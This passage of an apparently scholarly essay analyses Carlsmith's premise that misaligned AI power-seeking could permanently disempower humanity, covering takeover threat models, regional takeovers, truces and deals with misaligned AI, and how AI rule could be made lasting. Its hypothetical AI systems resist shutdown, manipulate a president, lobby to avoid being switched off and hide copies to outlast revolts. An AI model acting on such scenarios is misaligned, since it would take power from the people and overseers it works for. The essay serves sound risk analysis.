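Leonard Dung's 2024 argument reaches a similar conclusion but leaves much less room for the combined effects of many systems. Its premises are that by 2100 humanity will be able to build AI that could permanently disempower it; that someone will build such AI; that some of it will be misaligned; that some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity; and that this AI will succeed.

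Dung uses "capable" in a strong sense, in which the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is capable of beating him because Carlsen would win if he tried. An AI capable of disempowering humanity would likewise succeed if it tried, so Dung's last premise is nearly a tautology, as he admits. The only exception he sees is an attempt that begins before 2100 and succeeds afterwards. His first premise, which is about what people can build, includes the difficult question of whether humans could stop the AI. Carlsmith leaves that question to his fifth premise.

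Dung's premises don't cover a world in which no AI is capable of disempowering humanity or none is trying to. They therefore leave out many cases in which harm adds up. For example, a thousand fishing boats can empty a sea even though no boat could do it alone and every captain would prefer the fish to last. Even if the fleet as a whole counts as capable of emptying the sea, it isn't trying to.

He does allow for many systems in another sense. He expects that anyone able to train a powerful model could also run hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of it, and that the copies would coordinate easily. If "AI" can mean such a group, his argument covers systems that cooperate to take over. His definition of the outcome includes any condition in which humanity is permanently unable to determine its own future, so his conclusion could come true in ways that his premises don't describe. He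 accepts this and treats the probability of his premises as a lower limit, though his main reason is that people might release dangerous AI on purpose.

The table assumes that in every case the loss of power is permanent and affects nearly everyone.

| World | Does Carlsmith's fifth premise count it? | Do Dung's premises cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| One misaligned system deliberately takes over | yes | yes |
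| Misaligned systems cooperate in order to take over | yes | yes, if "AI" can mean a group |
| Misaligned systems each take a little, and none tries to take over | yes | no |
| Misaligned systems fight each other and push people aside without aiming to | yes | no |
| Somebody builds an AI system to seize power from humanity, and it does | no | no, but the conclusion would be true |
| Obedient AI systems replace people until nobody has any influence | no | no, but the conclusion would be true |

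Someone who doubts that any AI system will ever be able to overpower humanity has a strong reason to reject Dung's argument but a weaker reason to reject Carlsmith's. To reject Carlsmith's on similar grounds, they would also have to doubt that the gains of many weaker systems could add up faster than people reversed them.

### Losses and recoveries

A toy model shows how much depends on the rate of reversal. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let *h* be the share of decisive power that humans hold, starting at 100 percent. Each year they lose a fraction *f* of the power they still hold, and recover a fraction *r* of the power they have lost. Their share the next year is:

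h(next year) = h − f × h + r × (1 − h)

The share stops changing when losses and recoveries are equal, so that f × h = r × (1 − h). Solving for *h* gives:

h = r / (r + f)

| Yearly loss *f* | Yearly recovery *r* | Human share after 20 years | After 60 years | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 56% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 1% | 41% | 19% | about 17% |
| 5% | 0% | 36% | under 5% | 0% |

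AI systems take power at the same rate in all three cases, which differ only in people's ability to take it back. After 20 years, humans hold 41 percent of decisive power with a little recovery and 36 percent with none, so people living through one case could easily mistake it for the other. Their share would eventually settle at about 17 percent in the first case and fall towards nothing in the second. Even some recovery can leave people with little power, since they would end up with only about 2 percent of decisive power if they recovered 0.1 percent of their losses each year.

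The yearly loss is a total, so the result is the same whether one system takes 5 percent of what humans hold or 500 systems take 0.01 percent each. But the number of systems may affect what the result means. In the case with no recovery, each of the 500 systems would hold about 0.2 percent of decisive power after 60 years, and humans would still hold more than 20 times as much as any one of them. People might hold the balance of power if the systems mostly kept each other in check, like a small party in a divided parliament, but the same share might be almost useless if the systems all benefited from keeping people out. The model has only two sides, humans and AI systems, so its result is the same in both cases.

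It also keeps both rates constant, which is unrealistic. Carlsmith expects serious failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, and he notes that nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. If people responded to AI failures in the same way, losses would slow and recoveries would speed up after each incident. A cascade would instead speed up losses, causing decades' worth in a few days.

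People might also find it harder to recover power when they have less of it left. Suppose the amount they recover each year is *r* × *h* × (1 − *h*), which depends on their remaining share as well as on what they have lost. The human share then settles at 1 − *f*/*r* if *r* is larger than *f*, and otherwise falls towards zero. With both rates at 5 percent, it would fall towards zero instead of settling at half, although humans would still have about a quarter after 60 years. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, so the model can't show how likely the fifth premise is. It does show that anyone who expects small gains to add up to the threshold needs a reason to think that recovery will be very slow or will stop, for instance because AI systems control the weapons people would need.

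### When nobody seizes the power

AI systems could also come to run the world without seeking power. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this could happen simply because they do most jobs better and more cheaply than people. In the United States, pay for work has made up around 60 percent of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Companies produce what people want largely because people earn money and spend it. If AI systems did nearly all the work, most people would lose their wages and, with them, much of their influence over what the economy produces.

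Governments also listen to citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. States funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. AI could similarly reduce every government's need for its citizens, and automated police could make protest ineffective.

*Gradual Disempowerment* warns that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would not solve the problem, because people would come to depend on the state for money just as the state stopped needing their taxes. The companies could also spend their growing profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

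This outcome falls outside the fifth premise, however complete the loss of power, because the premise is that "this power-seeking" will scale, meaning the unintended kind described in the fourth premise. Carlsmith explicitly excludes from his estimate scenarios that don't centre on misaligned power-seeking, such as AI systems empowering the wrong people.

The exclusion makes sense because people could gradually lose their influence even if developers had completely solved misaligned power-seeking. Evidence for the third and fourth premises is therefore not evidence for gradual disempowerment. The remedies also differ. A better training method might prevent misaligned power-seeking, but *Gradual Disempowerment* says that aligning individual AI systems isn't enough, and suggests measures such as taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of important decisions. If one premise covered both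 dangers, it would also be hard to tell what a critic was rejecting.

On the other hand, permanently losing all influence is just as bad for people if nobody intended to take it from them. Treating the probability of Carlsmith's argument as the probability that AI will permanently disempower humanity gives too low a number, perhaps far too low. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees an additional 50 percent chance that humanity will gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction. Carlsmith says he would add a percentage point or two, but only for power-seeking scenarios that don't quite fit his premises.

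Misaligned power-seeking can also be hard to tell apart in practice from power-seeking on an owner's instructions. Suppose an AI system that runs a company lobbies against a new safety law. If the owners told it to lobby, nothing is misaligned. If it lobbies on its own initiative because the law would let regulators switch it off, that is misaligned power-seeking. The two cases could look identical to the politicians it lobbies.

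Some worlds would contain both a voluntary handover and power-seeking. Carlsmith imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees that are cleverer than humans and can design vaccines, win elections for their users and plan military campaigns. People would find it hard not to use them, and would give them more and more influence by doing so. The chimpanzees might come across opportunities to take power for themselves only later. A voluntary handover can therefore be the first stage of an outcome that the fifth premise counts. A sensible test for such mixed cases is whether people would have kept or regained power if no misaligned system had sought it. If so, the power-seeking caused the disempowerment, and the premise is true.

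Chin classifies sudden loss of control as the work of a single agent, and gradual loss of control as an unintentional result of many agents interacting. The fifth premise doesn't follow this division, because many agents can each seek power deliberately and still produce a combined result that none of them intended.

How much the exclusion matters depends on how likely gradual disempowerment is, and Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks it is less likely than its proponents suggest. He objects that they model only the feedback that worsens it and ignore the feedback that would slow it down, such as resistance from people who lose their jobs or their say. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters have gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects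 countries to diverge, since the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and China's government keeps tighter control over its companies. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could alone cause enough upheaval to change how, or whether, people develop it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* does consider whether people would notice and resist. It argues that economic, cultural and political pressures would reinforce each other, and that states with automated security forces could put down a revolt. Jedlička finds this discussion too brief, with some justification. But his examples of people resisting new technology don't show that they usually stop it, and he concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. He also accepts that gradual disempowerment could go on for a long time before any upheaval, and that a failed revolt might strengthen those already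 in power.

Resistance would make the fifth premise less likely too, because it would help people recover what they had lost. However, misaligned AI systems that are seeking power, unlike obedient ones, have their own reason to defeat a protest movement. They could hide what they were doing, discredit their opponents or pay people to take their side. Public resistance strong enough to stop gradual disempowerment might therefore not be enough to stop misaligned power-seeking.

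## Regional losses, ruling minorities and shared power

AI systems might take over one country but not its neighbours, or the world's banks but not its armies. The tilde in "~all of humanity" allows for a few people keeping their power, but Carlsmith gives no percentage. He also doesn't say whether he is counting people or judging the position of humanity as a whole.

### Three readings of "nearly all"

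The simplest reading is a headcount: the premise is true if nearly everyone has lost power. One difficulty is that a small share of humanity can still be a lot of people. If 99 percent of the world's 8 billion people lost power, the other 80 million would be slightly fewer than the population of Germany. The headcount would be the same whether they were farmers in scattered valleys or had Germany's government, army and factories.

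On a collective reading, the premise is true if humanity has lost its say in what happens to civilisation, regardless of how many individual people have lost power. This loss of say is roughly what Bales calls disenfranchisement. On another reading, the premise is true if the people who keep power are too few or too weak to affect the rest of the world.

Suppose misaligned AI systems control every country except the Netherlands, which has about 0.2 percent of the world's people. The Dutch still elect their government, and the AI systems leave them alone because the country has nothing useful to the systems. By headcount, this meets the threshold. It also meets the threshold if the remaining people count only when they can affect the rest of the world, because the Dutch can't. On a strict collective reading, it falls just short because some humans still decide what happens on a small part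 of the Earth.

A Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. If the AI systems needed those machines and couldn't yet build their own, the Dutch government could block all sales until the systems withdrew from Belgium. The number of people left over would be the same as before, but they would have a great deal of bargaining power, and humanity would clearly have a say.

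Counting the people who lose power can also understate the loss. AI systems might control every army, laboratory and large company while people everywhere still elect town councils and run their own shops. Most individuals would have lost little, because they never had much more influence than that, but humanity as a whole would have lost its say in everything beyond local affairs.

The collective reading fits the argument best, provided the tilde allows for pockets of self-government too weak to change the overall result. It matches the comparison with chimpanzees, which is between whole species. It also matches Carlsmith's later description, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), of AI systems that end up as "the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined, or dead", which is about who is in charge rather than how many people have lost power.

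### One country

Suppose a country of 50 million people puts AI systems in charge of its army, police and tax office. The systems then start ignoring the president, arrest the engineers who try to disconnect them, and keep collecting taxes. Other governments cut the country's data cables and close their borders, and the systems don't spread beyond it. The people inside have lost power about as completely as possible. But they are less than 1 percent of humanity, and human governments still run the rest of the world, so this falls short of the threshold on every reading.

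Carlsmith says an AI system has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its users nor its designers intended. He notes in an appendix to the 2025 essay that rogue systems might end up controlling only some fraction of civilisation. He doesn't call this a full loss of control or say how large the fraction would have to be to count as one, but he thinks his advice on preventing rogue behaviour applies to the lost fraction too.

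Population is a poor measure of how much power a regional takeover would give AI systems. If AI systems took over the United States, they would rule only about 4 percent of the world's people, but they would also have thousands of nuclear warheads and a large part of the world's computing power. Other governments might remain formally independent but need the systems' approval for every important decision. The takeover of one country could then come close to the threshold for humanity's permanent disempowerment.

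### One domain, everywhere

AI systems could instead control a single activity all over the world. Suppose they run nearly all banking and begin to refuse instructions from the banks' owners and from regulators. They now decide who gets a loan and which governments can borrow. Nearly everyone uses money, so nearly everyone has lost some power. Someone who counted the people affected but ignored how much power each had lost would put this case at the threshold.

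But losing some power over one part of life is much less than losing all power. Governments would still have courts, soldiers and printing presses. They could issue new banknotes, seize the banks' buildings and make people keep accounts by hand until engineers had built a replacement. This would be miserable and might cause a depression, but people would still have the power to do it.

Computing would be harder to isolate. Carlsmith notes that extra computing power would let a misaligned system run more copies of itself and train new AI systems. Lost computing power could also be hard to replace, since a factory for advanced chips costs billions of dollars. If hospitals, power grids and armies all depended on the same data centres, a system that controlled those centres could threaten to shut them all down. Control of finance could spread too, because money buys labour, equipment and political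 support, but people could interrupt that more easily by refusing the money.

Whether a worldwide loss in one domain stays limited therefore depends on how quickly people can manage without it. If they can do so before the AI systems use it to control other domains, humanity has suffered a serious loss but still has power. Otherwise, humanity may lose nearly all domains.

### A small group that rules with AI

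Suppose a president and 200 associates use an obedient AI army to conquer the world. Almost 8 billion people lose power, so by headcount this is clearly disempowerment. But the 201 rulers are human, and they make the decisions that shape civilisation. On the collective reading, humanity therefore keeps some power, though it is horribly unequally distributed.

Another reason the fifth premise excludes this world is that the AI systems did what their users intended. Carlsmith's estimate leaves out such scenarios, and Bales also sets these seizures of power aside as a separate danger. Neither suggests that the result would be acceptable.

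Carlsmith gives the example of a dictator who puts an AI general in charge of the army. The general has gone rogue if it starts ignoring the dictator's instructions or refuses to hand back the army, but not necessarily if it invades another country because the dictator wanted it to.

The 201 rulers might have the same trouble with their own AI systems. As long as misaligned systems still follow orders, the group holds power and humanity is still short of the threshold. But the conquest has made it much easier for the systems to take power, because they would now have to overcome one government instead of nearly 200. The systems also already run the army and the police, which, as Carlsmith notes, makes it easier to coerce people.

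If the systems then push the group aside, only 201 more people lose power, yet that is when humans stop deciding anything important. This is a strong reason not to use the number of people who lose power as the test.

It also raises a problem about causes, because an intended conquest disempowered nearly everybody and misaligned power-seeking disempowered only the last 201 people. As in other mixed cases, the test is whether people would have regained power if the AI systems had stayed obedient. Perhaps they would have, since dictators die and their heirs quarrel. In that case, the misaligned systems made a reversible loss permanent, and the premise is true. If the group would have ruled forever, the answer depends on whether power held by only 201 people counts as humanity's power. On the collective reading it does, so taking it from them would still make the premise true.

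The group might also rule in name only. Suppose the president signs 400 decrees a day, all drafted by AI systems. This alone proves little, because presidents already sign papers they haven't written. The president is a figurehead if the systems would refuse an order to give up control of the army.

The same is true if the systems would obey the order but manipulate the president into never giving it. Carlsmith counts a transfer of power as voluntary only if the people making it have not been manipulated or coerced. A world with a human ruler can therefore meet the threshold. Misaligned systems might even have put the president in office, since Carlsmith's 2021 list of ways for them to gain influence includes backing particular politicians or dictators.

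### Sharing power with systems that people can't remove

For most of his report, Carlsmith assumes that people won't let an AI system keep power it gained through misaligned behaviour. He drops this assumption in a short section on sharing power. People might be unable to take the power back, or unwilling to accept the consequences of trying. For example, a system might control weapons so powerful that continued fighting would be extremely destructive. People might then reach a compromise with the system or confine it to a limited domain.

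Imagine that a misaligned system and several governments agree to a truce after a short war. The system keeps a desert region with its data centres and solar farms, and people deliver spare parts once a year. In return, it leaves the rest of the world alone. This doesn't meet the threshold for permanent disempowerment, because although humans have given up something they can't get back, they are "not losing power entirely", in Carlsmith's words, and they still make most of the decisions that matter.

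Carlsmith doubts that an arrangement to share power with an AI system would last, because a system with long-term goals would keep having reasons and opportunities to gain more power. But the system might have stronger reasons to keep to the arrangement.

Carlsmith has since made a similar criticism himself, in the second essay of his 2025 series. He writes that people are often too vague about the idea that power is useful for most goals, and that he was somewhat guilty of this in his 2021 report. An AI system deciding whether to go rogue has to compare its best rogue option with its best alternative. That comparison depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed, what the system would have to do along the way, what would happen if it failed, and how satisfied it already is.

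A simple version of this comparison shows what could hold a truce together. Let *S* be the value to the system of keeping its present share, *V* the value of winning everything, and *p* its chance of winning. Suppose defeat is worth nothing and the system has no objection to fighting. It gains by breaking the truce if:

p × V > S, or equivalently p > S / V

With invented values, the truce changes as follows:

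| Situation | Value of keeping its share (*S*) | Value of winning (*V*) | Chance of winning it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original truce | 30 | 100 | above 30% |
| War would ruin half of what it could win | 30 | 50 | above 60% |
| Trade makes its share more valuable | 45 | 100 | above 45% |
| It needs an ally and must split the winnings | 30 | 50 | above 60% |
| It has no use for more than it has | 30 | 30 | no chance is high enough |

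Deterrence works by making victory less valuable or defeat worse. Carlsmith notes that taking over a damaged world might be less attractive to an AI system, just as a country gains less from conquering a neighbour whose cities it has to destroy. However, nuclear deterrence between states relies on each side knowing where to strike back. An AI system with hidden copies might not have what Carlsmith calls a "return address", and it could survive biological weapons that would kill its opponents. People would also have advantages, because the world's infrastructure is built mainly for them. The system in the desert would be easier to deter while it still needed spare parts from people.

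People who want different things can still cooperate through trade. Carlsmith describes hiring a contractor called Bob, who wants money for himself. The employer pays Bob, keeps him away from the company's bank account, and relies on the law to discourage theft. But if Bob became much better at hacking or avoiding detection, this arrangement might fail. A truce with an AI system has the same weakness, because its terms reflect what each side could do when they agreed to it.

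Rival AI systems could make a truce more stable by helping people enforce it. Bales suggests that systems which care about human flourishing might build institutions to restrain those that don't. Even systems with no concern for people would have to divide whatever they won together, so Carlsmith thinks anyone who predicts a joint takeover must explain why the AI systems would choose it over a deal that left some humans with a real share of power. He also warns that relying on powerful AI systems to check one another is dangerous, since they might team up or each separately stop working for people.

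A system with limited goals might keep a truce without threats. Carlsmith suggests that a system with short-term goals is more likely to give up power once it has finished with it, and that some objectives would benefit less than others from extra resources. But a system that people have to share power with has already fought for it, which is some evidence that its goals are neither short-term nor easily satisfied. It may have fought only to avoid being switched off, in which case a credible promise to leave it running could be enough. Years of good behaviour wouldn't prove this, because the system might still take more power if doing so became easy. Carlsmith says of humans that most won't devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

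The system also needs only one good opportunity, in any year, to break the truce, and this is the best argument for Carlsmith's pessimism. If such an opportunity has a 1 percent chance of coming up each year, the chance of at least one is about 40 percent over 50 years and 87 percent over 200.

But people might also find a way to remove the system or repair its goals. If their chance of doing so is 3 percent a year, against the system's 1 percent, they will succeed first about three times in four. However, a system that sees them getting close expects to lose its share soon, so it has less reason to keep the truce and more reason to strike early. A truce is therefore most likely to last if people can credibly promise not to use such an advantage, or to use it only in ways the system would accept.

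### Bargains before a takeover

People might do better to bargain with misaligned AI systems before the systems gain anything by force. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports the philosopher Will MacAskill's suggestion that a misaligned model might prefer a deal with humans to an attempted takeover. AI systems aren't currently entitled to pursue their own goals. The law professor Peter Salib told Transformer, "If you have no cooperative options, it just leaves the uncooperative one."

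A deal could require people to give up an enormous amount. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, considers an AI system that values each extra unit of resources as much as the last and has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe. People would have to offer it more than half of the universe's resources to make cooperation the better choice. The system might not believe so large an offer, and if people did hand over the resources, it might soon be able to seize the rest. If its chance of winning were 95 percent, people would have to offer more than 95 percent of the resources, and a deal that left humanity with so little might amount to disempowerment anyway.

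*Risk-Averse AIs* therefore proposes training AI systems to care less and less about each extra dollar. The suggested measure of how much a system values wealth of *w* dollars is:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

The value rises quickly at first, then levels off just below 1, and a larger α makes it level off sooner. Take α = 0.01. A 50 percent chance of limitless wealth, with nothing otherwise, is worth 0.5. Suppose the system thinks there is a 51 percent chance that people will keep a promise to pay it *x* dollars. It is indifferent between the two options when:

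0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) = 0.5

This gives *x* = 100 × ln 51, or about 393, so an offer of $394 is just enough to make the system cooperate. Spread over time, that is about 10 cents a day. Even with α 10,000 times smaller, the price is only about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day.

But no payment works if the system assigns a higher probability to winning a rebellion than to receiving the money. A system that is too risk-averse, meanwhile, might steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success rather than accept a 51 percent chance of $394. Training systems to be risk-averse could therefore make takeover less likely and petty theft more common, so the number of small incidents isn't a reliable measure of how close humanity is to permanent disempowerment.

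Companies also may or may not be able to train this attitude into an AI system that is misaligned in other ways. *Risk-Averse AIs* expresses cautious optimism, partly because the training would only have to produce a general preference for modest, likely payments. Carlsmith writes in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* that deals are more promising when a system's goals are short-term or easily satisfied. They are less promising for systems with long-term goals and an unlimited appetite for resources, which are also the systems most likely to break a truce. Rewards make little difference to a system that already dominates humanity.

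Timing therefore matters a lot. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* focuses on misaligned systems with at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. It suggests that a system's prospects would improve drastically once it could fully automate AI research, because this would make AI systems more powerful and weaken human oversight. The governments in the desert truce are bargaining much later, with an opponent that has already shown it can win something by fighting.

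### What a regional loss does to the odds

A regional takeover doesn't meet the threshold, but it can change the chance that AI systems will later meet it. A misaligned system that controls a country has tax revenue, factories and a population it can put to work. It also has less need to hide. Carlsmith notes that manufacturing and technology development can require infrastructure big enough to notice, but a system that ran the local police could build it openly. However, the fall of a country would frighten other governments far more than any laboratory test, and they might agree to restrictions they had rejected for years.

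A regional takeover would also be evidence about how dangerous AI is. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and a region falls in 80 percent of the hard cases and 20 percent of the easy ones. Suppose too that the resulting alarm lowers the chance of meeting the threshold from 60 to 45 percent if AI is hard to control, and from 10 to 5 percent if it is easy. The overall chance is 28.5 percent before anything happens and 37 percent after a region falls. It rises because people have learned that AI is probably hard to control, even though the alarm has made them safer than they would have been without it. If the alarm instead lowered the chance in the hard case to 20 percent, a region's fall would reduce the overall chance from 18.5 to 17 percent.

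Whether a regional loss spreads depends largely on how the remaining countries keep their independence. Carlsmith distinguishes local vulnerability to AI systems from global vulnerability, in which humanity keeps its power only because people succeed in restricting what AI systems can do, or because the systems choose not to seize power when they could. The remaining countries would have a good chance of containing the loss if they could defend themselves even after every AI system they used had turned against them. But they might soon lose power for the same reason as their neighbour if their armies and power grids ran on close relatives of the model that took it over. Carlsmith thinks the default path to superintelligent AI agents leads to global vulnerability of some kind.

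## What makes a loss of power permanent

A country that AI systems had taken over might be free again ten years later, and so might the whole world. The fifth premise counts only a permanent loss of power, but Carlsmith doesn't define "permanently", which could mean at least three things:

- *Outcome*: humans never in fact regain power.
- *Means*: humans have no realistic way to regain power.
- *Odds*: the chance that humans ever regain power is below some level, such as 1 percent.

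To regain power, people need only recover enough influence over civilisation that humanity no longer counts as disempowered. They don't have to restore the world as it was. Even a human dictator overthrowing the AI systems would be enough.

If AI systems kill everyone, the loss is permanent on all three readings. The readings can disagree when people survive.

### Testing the three readings

Suppose AI systems take over the world in 2065, and no revolt against them could succeed. In 2565 an enormous solar storm destroys most of their hardware, and people take back control. On the outcome reading, the loss was never permanent, even though about 20 generations lived under it. On the means reading, it was permanent for 500 years, because people had no way to cause a solar storm or plan around one, and then it stopped being permanent. The odds reading gives the same result, provided such a storm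 was unlikely enough.

The chance of a storm depends on the length of the period. If the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000, the total is about 5 percent over 500 years but 63 percent over 10,000 years. Any constant yearly chance makes a storm nearly certain over a long enough period, so anyone who judges permanence by the odds must either choose a period or explain why the yearly chance would fall.

People sometimes call something permanent even though it has ended, odd as that sounds. A permanent marker is still a permanent marker after a chemist finds a solvent for it. But if a doctor calls a patient's deafness permanent and the patient's hearing comes back, the doctor was wrong.

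Suppose the AI rulers could hand power back whenever they liked, but almost certainly never will. If they never do, the loss is permanent on both the outcome reading and the odds reading. Whether it is permanent on the means reading depends on the word "realistic". People can ask for their power back and the rulers can agree, so a way exists, but few would call it realistic if a request had a one-in-a-million chance of success. "Realistic" then means little more than "likely enough", which makes the means reading hard to distinguish from the odds reading.

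Carlsmith discusses a similar problem in a footnote about existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord describes that potential in terms of the futures still open to humanity. Carlsmith points out that very good futures would remain open even under a totalitarian regime or AI rulers, because the rulers could choose them "if they wanted". He writes that jumping out of a window is open to him in the same sense, although he won't do it. If a future stayed open merely because it was possible, AI systems could rule forever without closing any future that they had the power to choose.

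The obvious fix is to weight each future by its probability, but according to the footnote, this also causes problems. If a catastrophe is any large drop in the expected value of the future, then learning that the universe is much smaller than astronomers thought could count as a catastrophe, even though nothing has changed except what people know.

Reading "permanently" as a matter of odds has the same weakness. Suppose people living under AI rule think a revolt has a 20 percent chance of success, then discover that the AI systems have a hidden second army and lower their estimate to 0.1 percent. If permanence depended on their own estimate, the discovery would itself make the loss permanent. Carlsmith suggests asking instead what a person would conclude after six months of thought. That would help with careless estimates, but thinking would not reveal the hidden army, so the standard also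 has to specify what the person knows. He leaves these problems unresolved.

The outcome reading can also give the wrong answer. Suppose AI systems have ruled for 50 years, and a human revolt is a week from victory when an asteroid kills everyone. Humans never regain power, so on this reading the loss was permanent, even though they would have regained it within a week if the asteroid had missed.

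| Case | Outcome | Means | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A freak storm ends AI rule after 500 years | not permanent | permanent until the storm | permanent until the storm, if it was unlikely enough |
| AI rulers could hand power back but never do | permanent | permanent, unless asking counts as a realistic way | permanent |
| An asteroid kills everyone just before a revolt succeeds | permanent | not permanent before the asteroid | not permanent before the asteroid |

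The outcome reading fits the premise best if it requires that humans never regain power *because* of the AI systems' hold on it. The premise is about power-seeking that scales to the point of permanently disempowering people, so an unrelated asteroid shouldn't make it true. With this requirement, the 500-year rule is temporary and the rule of the systems that never hand power back is permanent. People's abilities and chances of success are then evidence about whether a loss will be permanent, as a scan is evidence about whether a patient's hearing will return.

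Sienicki and Sienicki take a similar position. They count a loss of control as permanent disempowerment only if realistic means of restoring control are permanently absent, so a finite interruption doesn't qualify, however complete it is. They also distinguish an outcome from its probability, so a low estimated chance of recovery doesn't show that a loss is irreversible.

### Why power-seeking could make a loss last

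Many disasters, such as the extinction of the dodo, do permanent damage without any AI system being involved. But when a disaster leaves people alive and determined to repair the damage, they usually make progress. Carlsmith's example is nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up and contain but "isn't *trying* to not get cleaned up". Radioactive caesium, one of the main contaminants around Chernobyl, loses half its radioactivity about every 30 years even if nobody does anything. It does nothing to avoid detection, and a method that removes it from one field will probably work on the next.

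Power-seeking systems would work against their own removal, so a method that worked once might never work again. For example, if people disconnected one data centre, the systems could move their software out of the others. If rebels communicated by radio, the systems could start listening in.

The chance that people succeed sooner or later depends on how their prospects change from one attempt to the next. If *p*₁ is the chance that the first attempt succeeds, *p*₂ the chance that the second succeeds after the first has failed, and so on, then:

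P(people ever succeed) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

Suppose every attempt to clean up a contaminated site has a 10 percent chance of working. After 30 attempts, the chance that at least one has worked is about 96 percent, and it keeps rising towards certainty with further attempts. Now suppose people are trying to overthrow AI systems that learn from each attempt, so the chance of success is 10 percent the first time, 5 percent the second, 2.5 percent the third, and so on. Even if people keep trying for ever, their chance of ever succeeding is only about 19 percent. In general, an opponent has some chance of surviving every attempt only if the chances of success in all the attempts add up to a finite total, as they do here, where the total is 20 percent.

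The example assumes that the AI systems learn faster than people do. If people learned equally fast, the chance might stay at 10 percent, and they would eventually win. They might also do better by preparing one serious attempt than by making many weak ones.

Carlsmith accepts that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer comparison than contamination, because they copy themselves well. Bacteria also become resistant to antibiotics without planning to. But bacteria can't anticipate a drug chemists haven't invented yet, and people have eradicated smallpox. An AI system that understood what the chemists were working on could interfere with their research before it produced anything.

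He also thinks the harm from AI systems that don't seek power is easier to limit. They can do only as much damage as their existing power allows, and they won't try to keep that power when people intervene. A faulty program that shut down half the world's power stations might kill millions, but engineers could replace it without resistance.

### How AI rule could last

Many rulers have tried to make their power permanent, and all have failed. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that history has kept changing partly because rulers die, can't fix the values of the next generation, and can't set up institutions that will reliably pursue their goals after they are gone. Advanced AI could remove all three limits. He uses the example of a roulette ball to answer the view that history is always changing, so the effects of present events will eventually disappear.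 The ball is unpredictable while the wheel spins, but it still settles in one slot.

He writes mostly about people who use AI to keep power, but much of the reasoning also applies to AI systems that hold power themselves.

MacAskill summarises a procedure for keeping an AI's goals from drifting. It comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, an October 2022 article by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman on Forethought's site. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. In the procedure, a government that dominates the world writes a constitution it wants to keep for ever. It trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce the constitution, and gives it control over the machines that do the work of soldiers and police. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no fire or bomb can destroy them all. Whenever the working version has learned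 enough that its goals might have changed, the government loads an original copy to check the working version. MacAskill compares this to the US Supreme Court being able to ask the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant.

AI rulers could do the same with their own goals in place of a constitution. However, the procedure requires somebody to know how to give an AGI the intended goals. Misaligned AI systems would be in power because people had failed to do this, and the systems might have the same trouble when they built more capable successors. They could avoid it by running only exact copies of themselves, but then they would stop improving, which would be safe only if they had no rivals who were still improving.

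A loss of power to an AI system could be permanent partly because the system need not die or hand over power to a successor. Stalin died in March 1953, and within three years his successor had denounced him to the party. MacAskill imagines that Stalin could instead have uploaded his mind and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. An AI system wouldn't need to invent mind uploading, because it could already move to new hardware when the old hardware wore out. It would also avoid the periodic succession crises that have often given a regime's opponents their best opportunity.

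A regime that depends on human soldiers can fall if they refuse to fire on a crowd. In Petrograd in 1917, whole regiments joined the protesters, and the tsar abdicated within days. An army of machines wouldn't change sides unless someone altered its software, and the rulers could search for anyone trying to build machines of their own. The rulers might not even need force. MacAskill thinks the subjects of a future dictatorship would be more likely to support it than to secretly hate it, because the rulers could design new beings, perhaps including people's biological children, to be content with it.

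An AI government could face fewer of the outside shocks that have brought down human governments, such as droughts, epidemics, new weapons and foreign armies. Advanced AI could predict many natural disasters and prepare for them. A solar storm, for example, would be less likely to end AI rule if the rulers had buried spare hardware. If a civilisation had already discovered nearly everything there was to discover, no inventor could upset the balance of power with a new weapon. A world government would also have no foreign enemies.

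MacAskill also describes how power could last without a single ruler. If defending territory were always much easier than attacking it, each group could keep whatever it held. He thinks this might be true of star systems, and that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star in the Milky Way. If AI systems did this before people overthrew them on Earth, humanity might regain its planet but never gain influence over the rest of the galaxy. That would be a real recovery, but it is debatable whether it would be enough to avoid permanent disempowerment, just as it is in Bales's case of a flourishing Earth in a galaxy run by AI systems.

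None of these mechanisms has to be complete when AI systems first take over, because a regime that is quite fragile at first can become permanent, provided it keeps getting more secure. MacAskill uses the phrase "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which rulers who are secure for 10 years use the time to make themselves secure for another 20, then for 40 after that. If their chance of losing power is 10 percent in the first period and halves in each later one, they have about an 81 percent chance of ruling for ever, by the same calculation as for the failed revolts. If the chance stays at 10 percent per period, they have only a 35 percent chance of keeping power through the first ten periods, a little over 10,000 years, and they eventually lose it.

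### AI rule can change without ending

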